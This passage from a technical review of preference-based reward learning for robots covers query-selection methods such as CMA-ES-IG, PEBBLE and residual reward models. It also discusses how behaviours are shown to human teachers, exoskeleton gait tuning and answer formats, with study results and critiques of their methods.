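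Despite its name, the 2026 algorithm does not calculate information gain. It uses clustering to keep the options apart, as information gain would, but the options no longer need to have equal estimated rewards. It uses the belief only to estimate the teacher's weights, not to choose queries. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version, which was meant to choose the most informative set of samples. The exact search took too long, so the software approximated it by choosing a representative sample from each cluster.

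### Where CMA-ES-IG wins and loses in simulation

In the 30-round ranking simulations described earlier, Dennler and colleagues used 100 scripted teachers to compare information gain, plain CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG. They measured alignment, regret and quality, which is the average true reward of the options in a query. The alignment and quality figures below are averages over the 30 rounds.

| | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
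|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Alignment, CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Alignment, information gain | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Quality, CMA-ES-IG | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Quality, CMA-ES | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Quality, information gain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Time per query, CMA-ES-IG | 4.1 ms | 3.9 ms | 4.4 ms | 5.3 ms |
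| Time per query, CMA-ES | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Time per query, information gain | 418 ms | 805 ms | 2,287 ms | 6,256 ms |

With four or eight features, information gain learned the reward significantly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG, by both alignment and regret. With eight, even plain CMA-ES achieved significantly better alignment than CMA-ES-IG. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG significantly outperformed information gain on both measures. Its average regret with 32 features was 1.45, compared with 2.12 for information gain, though none of the methods learned 32 weights well in 30 rankings.

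CMA-ES-IG showed the best options at every size, while the options chosen by information gain averaged a reward of zero, as expected from the geometry. It was also about 100 times faster than information gain with four features and more than 1,000 times faster with 32. When each handover lasts nine seconds, a 0.4-second wait hardly matters, but one of more than six seconds noticeably lengthens the session.

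Dennler and colleagues then simulated four more realistic tasks: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Each task had four features. CMA-ES-IG again showed significantly better options. In driving, their average quality was 0.66, compared with 0.58 for CMA-ES and 0.01 for information gain. Information gain had the best average alignment on all four tasks, but the researchers conclude that CMA-ES-IG was no more than 0.03 worse, a margin they consider too small for people to notice. However, the paper gives conflicting figures for the voice task. Its main table shows alignment of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, a difference of 0.05, which is larger than that margin. Its appendix shows 0.93 and 0.94.

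### Fourteen people, a JACO arm and a Blossom robot

The JACO and Blossom study tested whether people notice the improvement. Each of the 14 participants used all three methods with both physical robots, with a different method for each of the three objects the JACO arm handed over and each of the three emotions Blossom expressed (happiness, sadness and anger). They taught with each method for five minutes before rating it. Every method chose its queries in less than a second, so waiting time is unlikely to explain the results. Dennler and colleagues first reported the study in 2024, so participants probably used the earlier version of CMA-ES-IG.

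Participants rated perceived adaptation by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "The robot has become more competent over time because of my interaction with it." They also rated ease of use, and after finishing with each robot they ranked the three methods. The figures below combine both robots. The main text gives the scale for both ratings as 0 to 8, but the 2026 appendix gives it as 1 to 7.

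| Mean | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adaptation | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Preference rank, 0 (worst) to 2 (best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People thought the robots adapted more with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain (p = 0.009) or plain CMA-ES (p = 0.033). They also preferred CMA-ES-IG to both (p = 0.009 and p = 0.022). It was significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but its difference from information gain was not significant (p = 0.223).

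Plain CMA-ES did not score significantly higher than information gain for perceived adaptation (p = 0.797), even though its options improved in simulation. People may not notice the improvement if they can't see how the options differ. Dennler and colleagues suggest that similar options also cause ranking errors, which steer the search towards worse behaviour.

The study measured people's perceptions, not whether the robot recovered a known reward. The handovers had four features and the gestures had six. Information gain was more accurate in the simulations with four and eight features, so participants may have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less well. The researchers also combined the results for the two robots to increase statistical power, and the combined results don't show how large the benefit was for handovers alone. All the participants were university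 students aged 19 to 32, and Dennler and colleagues call for tests with people with limited mobility, who might benefit most from a personalised robot arm.

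## Choosing pairs when the reward is a neural network

A weighted sum of four features has only four weights, so 1,000 sampled weight vectors cover the possibilities fairly well. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained reward networks from comparisons. Each network had three layers of 256 units and more than 130,000 adjustable parameters, too many for any practical sample to cover. Individual parameters also mean little, since swapping two units in a layer rearranges the parameters without changing the reward. The robot therefore can't keep an exact belief about the reward, and without one it can't calculate exact information gain.

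Ideally, the robot would ask the question that would most improve its behaviour. To find that question, the software would have to work out how the robot would behave after being retrained on each possible answer to each candidate question, which Lee and colleagues note is intractable.

### Substitutes for a belief

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward networks that learn from the same answers but start from different random numbers. Their predictions tend to agree where the answers have settled the matter, and may differ elsewhere. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement works as follows:

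1. The software cuts segments from the robot's practice and draws a large batch of random pairs.
2. Each network adds up its reward over each segment and predicts the teacher's answer with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The software calculates the standard deviation of the networks' predictions for each pair.
4. The teacher compares the pairs with the highest standard deviations.
5. All the networks train on the enlarged set of answers.

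Suppose three networks have been trained on a few dozen answers about cup handovers, none of which involved a laptop. Pair X shows two ordinary handovers. In pair Y, one handover goes around a laptop and the other passes over it. In pair Z, one handover reaches the person and the other drops the cup. For pair Y, the first network gives the route around the laptop 2.2 more reward than the route over it, the second rates them equally, and the third gives it 2.2 less. The networks therefore predict that the teacher will prefer the route around the laptop with probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10.

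| | Pair X | Pair Y | Pair Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the first option | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain, if the networks are three equally likely rewards | 0 bits | 0.35 bits | 0 bits |

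The disagreement rule selects pair Y. Answer entropy, a simpler rule, selects pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50/50. In this example it ranks X and Y equally, and volume removal has the same flaw.

Disagreement is still a crude measure. Three networks are a very small sample, and because they are trained on the same answers, they can all make the same error with high confidence. They can also disagree about two clips that look identical to a person.

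Because retraining is slow, the software selects queries in batches, and the pairs in a batch should also differ from one another. Lee and colleagues used batches of 64 or 128 queries for simulated manipulation. If the software takes the 64 highest-scoring pairs, the teacher may get 64 versions of the laptop question. One remedy is to group similar pairs and ask about one from each group.

The robot's behaviour also has to be varied. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and a teacher can't say much about two clips of flailing. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore explores before the first query, earning a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

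r_explore(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest of the states the robot has already visited, so the reward is higher where the robot has rarely been.

Many methods draw their pairs from the current policy, which keeps the questions relevant to the robot's current behaviour. If a robot has learned to collect reward by hovering beside the person's hand without letting go of the cup, its latest clips will show this and the teacher can reject it. However, clips from a single policy tend to look alike, which also limited the rollouts in the CRED study.

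### PEBBLE and few-shot preference learning

Besides early exploration, PEBBLE's main addition to the 2017 method was to recalculate the reward of all the robot's stored experience whenever the reward networks changed, so that the robot could keep learning from it. With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, simulated walking and running robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward. Manipulation tasks took far more answers, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 for the hardest tasks. At five seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person nearly 70 hours.

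Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced this by first training the reward networks on ten other tasks, such as opening windows. The training method was designed to find a starting point from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task. Each time new answers arrived, they reset the networks to that starting point and adapted them again using every answer so far. On six new simulated tasks, the robots generally matched PEBBLE's performance with a twentieth of the scripted answers, though that could still mean 2,500 answers for a task that had taken 50,000. The earlier training used 1.5 million scripted comparisons, which are easy to produce only if someone already has a reward for the earlier tasks.

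They also tried the method on a physical Franka arm, using policies trained in simulation. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block to two targets, it missed by an average of 19 cm and 6 cm, compared with 28 cm and 17 cm for PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but all the averages fell outside the researchers' definition of success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

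In both studies, choosing queries actively helped on only some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy both beat random selection on a simulated four-legged robot and on most of the harder manipulation tasks. They made no real difference for the simpler walking and running robots, or for closing a drawer and opening a window. Hejna and Sadigh found that disagreement helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and had little effect on others. Perhaps almost any pair is informative enough when the task is easy. These comparisons all used scripted teachers, which can answer any question, so the benefit is probably smaller with human teachers.

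Hejna and Sadigh saw this problem when they turned to human answers. The pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to people, for instance because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly. The researchers let teachers skip a query and mixed in more random pairs, partly giving up active selection to get questions that people could answer.

With these changes, one expert taught four simulated tasks. The pre-trained networks learned more from the answers than PEBBLE did on three of them. The exception was door closing, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. The expert also skipped fewer queries on the two manipulation tasks, probably because the pre-trained reward led the robot to handle objects early on, which made its clips easier to tell apart. On a simulated reaching task, four people gave 48 answers per method, and the pre-trained networks did better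 for all four. Performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

PEBBLE's own results with human teachers are demonstrations by its authors, who watched one-second clips of simulated robots. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also used 200 answers to correct a two-legged robot that had earned the maximum score on the benchmark's reward by walking on one leg.

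### Learning a correction to a prior reward

Both of those methods leave the reward for the new task entirely to the teacher's answers. Often someone can write down a rough reward in a few minutes. For pressing a button, it might be that the gripper should be close to the button and the button close to its pressed position. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep a rough reward of this kind and use the teacher's answers to learn only a correction:

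r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here s is the robot's state, a is its action, r₀ is the prior reward and r′ is the correction from an ensemble of three networks. The software rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1. Because the prior steers the robot towards the task from the start, the teacher should see sensible behaviour sooner.

The researchers tried three sources for the prior: a hand-written formula, code written by the language model GPT-5, and a reward learned from demonstrations. With scripted teachers, all three generally led to faster learning than PEBBLE on eight simulated tasks. The GPT-5 prior did best for manipulation but was slower than the hand-written one for walking. When they cut each batch from 50 answers to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while robots with a hand-written or GPT-5 prior stayed at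 85% or higher. The prior learned from demonstrations performed less well with such small batches.

The prior also helped when the scripted teacher made mistakes. In a button-pressing task where 10% of answers were wrong, the success rate was 16% without a prior and 99% with the hand-written one. At 15% wrong answers, these figures fell to 2% and 46%. The robot still eventually succeeded every time when the sign of the hand-written prior was reversed, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that lower values go with better behaviour. Learning this takes enough correct answers, so a bad prior can still do harm when the teacher gives only a few.

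In the one test with people, five volunteers compared simulated clips of an arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 answers. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with a simple hand-written prior than with PEBBLE. The screen showed each clip's total reward, which may have influenced the volunteers.

Cao and colleagues also tested policies on a real Franka arm, after training them in simulation with scripted answers. The methods differed most when the arm had to pick up a block and move it to a target. After 800,000 training steps, the arm succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts with the prior and in none with PEBBLE. For simple reaching and pushing, both methods ended at 90% or above. The behaviour therefore works on a physical robot, but training it took up to 8,000 answers, and nobody has shown that a person could teach it this way.

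### Training policies that people can tell apart

DAPPER, the walking-robot method mentioned earlier, makes the clips more varied by changing how the robot produces them. Instead of revising the last policy after every reward update, Kadokawa and colleagues train a new one from scratch and keep the old ones. Each query compares the newest policy with an older one, and the teacher can answer "can't decide". A second network, the discriminator, learns from these answers to predict which pairs a person could decide between. The next policy then trains on a mixture of two rewards:

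r = 0.4 × (learned preference reward) + 0.6 × (predicted ease of deciding)

The second term encourages the robot to find behaviours that the teacher can easily rank against the old ones. The discriminator is also meant to favour older policies that give a clear comparison, but at the published setting the policy giving the clearest comparison would be only about 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the one giving the least clear. Most of the benefit must therefore come from training distinctive policies.

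To make their scripted teacher realistic, the researchers first measured when people can decide. Five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot and judged which of two simulated robots was closer to it in body height and tilt. They each answered the same 105 queries, at about seven seconds per answer. The researchers measured how far each behaviour ξ was from the target as

d(ξ) = (1/√n) Σ_k |f_k(ξ) − f_k*|

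where f₁ to f_n are the features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and f* is the target. What matters for deciding is the gap between the two distances, |d(A) − d(B)|. Suppose the target is a level body 45 cm high. A level body at 53 cm and another at 37 cm look quite different, but both have a distance of 0.14, so the gap is zero. A body at 61 cm with an 8-degree tilt has a distance of 0.57, so its gap from either of the others is about 0.42.

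When the gap was small, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time, but all five always decided when it was above 0.4. The researchers then tested learning with scripted teachers that decided only when the gap exceeded 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. DAPPER needed the fewest answers in each case. At 0.4, the version without the ease-of-deciding reward needed more than three times as many, and methods that drew clips from a single policy did not learn the target within 2,000 queries. DAPPER also did best when the scripted teacher could decide every pair, so some of its advantage comes from more varied behaviour.

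The team transferred learned policies to a real robot, but people answered only the questions used to set the thresholds, and they were matching a video instead of expressing their own preferences. The teacher also has to wait while each policy trains from scratch.

### Spreading a few answers over many clips

A robot can also learn more from each human answer by copying it to similar pairs. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this using a network already trained on videos of everyday human activities to turn each clip into a list of numbers. The software then matches clips the teacher has judged with clips nobody has judged, using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

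Suppose the teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and the robot has two new clips, C and D. The software splits C's matching weight of 0.5 into 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, and does the reverse for D. The score for "C is better than D" is then

4 × (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.6

on a scale from −1 to 1. With more judged pairs, the software combines the evidence from all of them. It discards new pairs with scores near zero and trains the reward on the rest, together with the teacher's original answers.

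The average success rate across four simulated manipulation tasks, with ten scripted answers each, was 68%. It was 31% using only those ten answers, and 80% when a scripted teacher also labelled the additional pairs.

In the physical test, a person compared videos to teach a Sawyer arm, giving only five answers for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The robot also had 50 recorded attempts at each task, half of them successful. It lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven, compared with five of ten for each task using the human answers alone. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. Both tasks also had an obvious right outcome, so similar-looking clips should probably get similar answers. That may not hold for handovers, where a few centimetres of clearance could reverse someone's preference while barely changing the video.

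### Peeling with a knife

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgements of quality, but no comparisons, for a demanding task on a physical arm. The team first used 50 to 200 demonstrations to teach a seven-jointed Kinova arm to peel vegetables and fruit. One expert then gave each recorded peel an overall score from 0 to 9 and assigned every half-second of movement to one of six thickness categories. A network learned to predict a combination of the two ratings from the robot's camera images, force readings and actions. The robot then learned small corrections to its original movements, giving more weight to recorded actions that the expert's judgements favoured.

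This raised the number of successes in five trials from three to five on apples and from four to five on potatoes. The average score rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes. With so few trials per condition, the scores are more informative than the success rates.

The two kinds of judgement gave the robot different information. On apples, it succeeded in two of five trials when it learned only from thickness and in none when it learned only from the overall score. A preference query about whole peels would have a similar weakness, because one answer doesn't show where the knife went too deep. Comparing short segments could help locate those cuts, but a teacher couldn't judge from half-second clips whether the whole peel was smooth and continuous.

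Lin and colleagues aimed to match one expert's fixed standard. They note that other people might weigh thickness, smoothness and defects differently, and leave adapting the reward to those people for future work.

### What general reward models can supply

General reward models such as Robometer and RoboReward, both from 2026, could reduce the number of questions the teacher has to answer. Given a video and an instruction, they can often rate dropping a cup as worse than delivering it. Such a model could serve as the prior in a residual reward model, with the correction learned from the teacher's answers. None of the studies above tried this, but the closest test used a GPT-5 prior, which worked well in simulation.

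How much this would save depends on the task. The general models that Tian and colleagues tested judged tool use only slightly better than guessing, so a robot learning to peel apples would probably gain little from them. A confident mistake could also be hard to undo, because the correction Cao and colleagues used can change the reward at each step by at most one standard deviation of the prior.

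Even an accurate general model can't infer personal preferences that the instruction doesn't mention. Two people may both ask the robot to hand them a cup, but one wants the robot to keep its distance and the other cares mainly that the cup stays level. If they use the same words, the model will give the same video the same score for both. Adding "stay well away from me" would help, but it doesn't specify how many centimetres away or how much tilt the person would accept in exchange.

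It would be sensible to have the general model filter out failed handovers and the teacher compare the successful ones. The teacher would then answer fewer questions, but they would probably be harder. Comparing a delivered cup with a dropped one takes little thought, but two good handovers may be about equally close to what the person wants, and DAPPER's participants were most often unable to decide when the options were that evenly matched.

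## Showing the behaviours to the teacher

Even a well-chosen query is useless if the teacher can't perceive how its options differ. The robot can perform the behaviours in front of the teacher, or the teacher can watch a video, a simulation or a path drawn on a picture of the scene. Each medium leaves something out. For example, if the teacher compares silent clips, the robot can't learn whether the teacher minds motor noise, even if one of its features measures that noise.

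### Live robot, video, simulation or drawn path

The table compares the four for a query with two nine-second handovers.

| | Live robot | Video | Simulation | Path on a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Visible | Visible at normal playback speed | Visible, if the simulator's timing is right | Missing, unless marked |
| Closeness | Visible from the teacher's own seat | Depends on the camera | Visible from any angle | Visible only in the plane of the picture |
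| Motor noise | Audible | Audible with a soundtrack | Usually missing | Missing |
| Force | Noticeable on contact | Hard to judge | Hard to judge | Missing |
| Minimum viewing time | 18 s, plus resetting the arm | 9 s side by side | 9 s side by side | A few seconds |
| Safety | Both options must be safe near the teacher | Each option must be safe to film once | No physical risk | No physical risk |

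A live robot conveys the most but takes the longest. In five minutes, a person ranking the nine-second handovers of Dennler and colleagues three at a time could finish at most 11 rankings, and fewer given the time needed to reset the arm and think about each answer. With Blossom's five-second gestures, the limit would be 20.

Even a live robot can only show differences that the designers have left in. Dennler and colleagues scaled every handover to nine seconds for consistency, so a teacher could express a preference for a faster final approach but not for a shorter handover.

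Some of the most useful queries are too dangerous to show live. A robot learns little about the limits of a preference from acceptable behaviour alone (see the section on preparing behaviours), but nobody should have to sit through a near miss to answer a question. For a video, the robot can perform the risky handover once with a dummy in the chair. A simulation can show it with no physical risk. However, a handover ten centimetres from the face may look fine on a screen but feel much too close in person.

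Simulation also lets the teacher compare two actions from the same moment. After a real robot pushes a cup to the left, someone has to put the cup back before the robot can show a push to the right. This matters for robots that ask questions partway through a task, as in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023). In that study, 22 people answered online queries about a simulated car by choosing between next actions, such as slowing down and moving one lane to the right. On a seven-point scale for whether the questions offered reasonable options, participants gave the method an average of 4.95, compared with 3.41 for one that asked at random moments.

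A lane change is easy to imagine from a description, but the next small movement of a robot arm is not, and Myers and colleagues name this as a limitation. They suggest simulating both movements for the teacher and leaving out queries that are still hard to answer, but they haven't tested either idea. When they ran their method on a physical Fetch arm pushing a cup, a program answered the queries.

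None of the studies discussed here had people answer the same queries on a physical robot and on a screen, so none measures how the medium affects the learned reward. The closest evidence is indirect. In the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing queries by information gain made them easier to answer both in simulation and with a real Fetch robot, but the tasks differed and nobody checked the reward learned on the Fetch. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of answering on a screen with that of guiding a real arm, so the kind of teaching changed along with the medium.

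A direct and fairly simple test would have the same people answer the same queries in both media, then check which learned reward better predicts their choices between new live behaviours. Until someone runs this test, a cautious designer could ask most questions on a screen and have the robot perform the few best candidates live.

### Camera angle and playback

Because a camera flattens the scene, a view from directly above shows the teacher how far the gripper stays from a person but not how high it moves. From the side, it may be the other way round. If two handovers differ mainly in their distance from the camera, the teacher may have to guess, and the belief update will treat the guess as evidence about their preferences. Showing two views would help, but it would give the teacher twice as much to watch. The studies here did not test different camera angles, so the best guide is to choose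 a view that shows the features in which the query's options differ most.

Playing two clips side by side halves the viewing time and lets the teacher compare them moment by moment, but the teacher can't watch both grippers closely at once. When the clips play one after the other, the teacher can give each full attention but has to remember the first while watching the second. Replay reduces both problems, and a simulation like that of Merker and colleagues can allow unlimited replays. On a live arm, each replay of a handover takes another nine seconds plus the reset.

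### Whole trajectories or segments

Short segments save time but cut off what happens next. In the residual reward work of Cao and colleagues, a standard segment covered 50 of the 500 steps in a manipulation attempt. A teacher may see an arm heading towards a window handle without seeing whether the arm gets there.

The usual choice model adds up the reward within each segment and ignores whatever follows. Suppose a robot earns more reward at each step the closer its gripper is to a cup. In segment A, the gripper moves steadily from 20 cm away to 5 cm away. In segment B, it hovers 6 cm away throughout. B has the higher total, because its average distance is 6 cm and A's is 12.5 cm. A person might well prefer A, because the gripper is about to reach the cup, while in B it looks stuck. The software would then treat that answer as evidence that being further from the cup is better.

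Myers and colleagues use a choice model that does look ahead:

P(teacher picks action a₁) = 1 / [1 + exp(β(Q(a₂) − Q(a₁)))]

Q(a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a now and then acts as well as it can, and β is the rationality coefficient. This model fits a teacher who thinks about where a movement is leading. It also assumes that the teacher can predict the rest of the task well, which may be hard when the options are two small arm movements.

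Whole trajectories show the teacher how both attempts end, which segments may not. But they take longer to watch, and the teacher's answer doesn't show which part of the movement decided it. Segments therefore suit continuous qualities such as smoothness better than tasks where success depends on the last few seconds.

### Left, right, first and last

Some people favour one side of the screen when the options are close. We can model this by adding a constant to the reward of whatever appears on the left. With a constant of 0.5, the teacher would choose the left option 62% of the time when the two are equally good. If the software always puts the robot's newest behaviour on the left, the robot will wrongly learn that new behaviours are slightly better. If the software randomises the sides, the teacher will choose the newest of two equally good behaviours 50% of the time. The teacher still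 favours the left, but this now adds noise to the answers instead of a false preference for new behaviours.

The software should also randomise the order in which behaviours are shown, because a teacher may remember the last one best or judge later ones by the standard of the first. Occasionally repeating a pair with the sides or the order reversed would show whether the teacher's answers depend on the behaviours or on their positions.

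### Two options or more

A ranking of K behaviours has K! possible outcomes, so it can convey at most log₂(K!) bits. Larger queries can therefore seem worthwhile, even with a live robot arm that takes nine seconds per handover.

| Options in the query | Most bits per ranking | Viewing time | Most bits per minute of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 18 s | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 27 s | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 36 s | 7.6 |

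These figures assume that the teacher remembers every option perfectly. Dennler and colleagues used four options per ranking with scripted teachers in simulation but only three with people, citing research that puts short-term memory capacity at about four items. That leaves little room for anything else the teacher must remember, such as a good handover from an earlier query. The researchers didn't test whether people would rank two or four options more accurately than three.

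### The CMA-ES-IG screen

A well-designed screen can reduce how much the teacher has to remember. On the one Dennler and colleagues built for the JACO and Blossom robots, the teacher clicked boxes to watch three behaviours and dragged them into order.

A pilot study showed that this wasn't enough, because participants needed a way to refer back to behaviours from earlier queries. The researchers added a slot labelled "Favorite". If the second query contained an especially good handover, the teacher could put it in the slot and look at it again during the eighth. The slot held only one behaviour, which the teacher could replace with a better one.

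The favourite mainly helps the teacher, because the published algorithm updates its estimate only from the ranking of the three new behaviours and does not use the teacher's preference for the favourite over all of them. The iterated-correction variant of DemPref, described earlier, does use this information, by carrying the winner of each query over into the next. The winner then takes up a place in each new query, and the teacher has to judge it again every time.

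A third control, the "View Predicted Best" button, let teachers see the behaviour with the highest estimated reward at any time. With this button, queries can be chosen to be informative without also having to show what the robot has learned. The button was available with all three query-selection methods, yet people still thought the robot adapted more with CMA-ES-IG. Perhaps they judged progress mainly by the options they had to rank, or perhaps they seldom used the button. With the arm, each press also added nine seconds of watching.

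### The residual reward screen

Cao and colleagues built a simpler screen for their window-opening task. It played two simulated segments side by side and showed each segment's return (the sum of its rewards) above the animation. Five volunteers read a description of the task and did a short practice round, then chose between segments by pressing the left or right arrow key. They answered 20 queries at a time, up to a total of 400, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties.

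The researchers intended the return as a tiebreaker for ambiguous pairs. To show that volunteers didn't simply follow it, they give an example and report that in similar comparisons most people chose the segment with the *lower* return, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. This is reassuring for pairs where people have an opinion, but it is little evidence about the ambiguous pairs, where volunteers were supposed to use the return to decide.

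Suppose a volunteer can't tell the options apart in 120 of the 400 queries, and agrees with the benchmark's reward in 90% of the other 280. If the volunteer guesses on the 120 ambiguous pairs, about 312 of the 400 answers will match the benchmark, or 78%. If the screen shows each option's return from the benchmark and the volunteer follows it on those pairs, 372 will match, or 93%. This improvement comes entirely from the displayed return, since the volunteer's own judgement is the same in both cases.

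The display could therefore make people look like better teachers than they are. It could also change answers on pairs that aren't ambiguous, if a volunteer slightly prefers one segment but sees a much higher return above the other and chooses that one instead. The comparison with PEBBLE is less affected if volunteers saw the return with both methods, since both would have received the same kind of help.

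Cao and colleagues' explanation implies that the number came from the benchmark's true reward, which a robot learning someone's personal preferences wouldn't have. Displaying the robot's current learned reward instead would be worse, because hesitant teachers would tend to confirm the current estimate, including its mistakes. The "View Predicted Best" button carries less of this risk because it doesn't show a score for the options the teacher is judging.

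Cao and colleagues did not test a version with the number hidden. Hiding it in a random half of the queries would show how often it changes people's answers. Displaying it only after the teacher has answered would keep it from influencing that answer, though teachers might still learn to imitate the score.

### Exoskeletons: behaviour that the teacher feels

To compare two gaits, someone wearing a walking exoskeleton has to walk in one, remember how it felt, and then walk in the other. A video wouldn't help much, because the aim is comfort. Wearers of the Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, don't need to put any effort into walking, so we can't infer which gait they prefer from the energy they use.

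Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers to compare each gait with the one before, because people had difficulty remembering more than two walks at once. This gives 19 comparisons from 20 walks. Judging the gaits in separate pairs would give 10, and comparing each gait with the previous two would give 37. In the paper's simulations, separate pairs led to the slowest learning.

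Their algorithm, CoSpar, works as follows:

1. The software keeps a Gaussian-process estimate of how much the wearer likes each gait in a precomputed library.
2. It draws one plausible set of ratings from that estimate and selects the gait with the highest rating.
3. The wearer walks in it for as long as they like, then says whether it was better or worse than the previous gait. They can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.
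4. The software updates its estimate and repeats the process.

Early draws vary widely, so the wearer tries many different gaits. Later draws tend to cluster around the good ones, and the wearer spends less time in uncomfortable gaits than a rule that chose gaits only for their information might require.

Three people without mobility impairments each completed 20 walks to find their preferred step length from 15 options between 8 and 18 cm, spaced according to what users could tell apart. Afterwards, each person walked with the step lengths that the model rated highest, average and lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as the model predicted. One participant then repeated the procedure with two pairs of settings, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and those rankings were also consistent with the model. This test is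 fairly easy because it uses gaits that the model rates far apart. It shows that the model had found good and bad regions, but not that the top-rated step length was the best one.

CoSpar becomes impractical with more settings. Ten values for each of six settings make a million gaits, and the software has to update its estimate for all of them after every walk. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces a successor, LineCoSpar, which considers only a small set of gaits in each round. The set consists of the gaits along one random line through the current favourite and those the wearer has already tried or suggested.

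Six people, again without mobility impairments and new to exoskeletons, used it to adjust step length, duration, width and height, and pelvis roll and pitch. Each completed 30 walks, giving at most 29 comparisons. They started and stopped every walk themselves, and could repeat a gait before answering without it counting towards the 30. In six more walks, the researchers ran an unannounced check, comparing the gait that the model rated highest with four random ones. Four people preferred the top-rated gait all four times, one preferred it three times, and one only once.

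That is 20 out of 24 overall, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. But the method clearly failed for one person, and random gaits are a weak baseline for a gait that took 30 walks to find. The model's choice may also have felt more familiar, since later walks tend to resemble it.

The order of the walks creates another difficulty, because the newer gait always came second in the 30 learning walks. Someone still getting used to the machine may find each walk easier than the last, and the software would attribute the improvement to the gait. Tiredness would have the opposite effect. Tucker and colleagues note that preferences may change over time and leave adapting to such changes for future work. Repeating an early gait later in the session would be a simple way to check whether the wearer's opinion of it has changed.

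Each answer also takes far longer than it would on a screen. The 36 walks took about an hour, or roughly 100 seconds each, after another hour of explanation and fitting. The short clips used by Christiano and colleagues took a few seconds to judge.

This burden would be hard to avoid by calculating comfort from the robot's data. The preferred step lengths in the 2020 study ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the full available range. The researchers also tested two opposing formulas for stability, one that rewarded gaits that keep the body's weight over the point of support and another that rewarded more dynamic walking. The first formula correctly predicted all of one participant's choices, while the second predicted 12.5% of them. For another participant, the second formula predicted every choice correctly and the first predicted half.

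More recent work has applied preference learning to exoskeletons that assist the wearer's own movement, including *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026). The Atalante is meant for people who can't walk unaided, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences from the participants in their studies. A wearer with little sensation in the legs might have to judge a gait by balance, upper-body movement or watching their own feet.

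## What the teacher is allowed to answer

After watching a query, a teacher can pick a winner, call the behaviours about equal, move a slider, put several behaviours in order, or explain the reason for their choice. Richer answers can teach the robot more from the same viewing time, but they take more effort and leave more room for mistakes. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this trade-off for binary ratings, which teachers can give quickly and with little effort but which the robot needs in greater numbers.

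In any format, an answer with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits. A forced choice is therefore limited to one bit (log₂ 2) and a ranking of three behaviours to about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6), as stated earlier. An answer reaches its limit only if the robot considers every value equally likely beforehand and the teacher would be certain which one to give.

| Answer format | Possible answers | Most bits | Extra work for the teacher |
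|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of two | 2 | 1.0 | None |
| Choice of two, or "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 | Deciding whether the difference matters |
| Ranking three | 6 | 2.6 | Watching and remembering a third behaviour |
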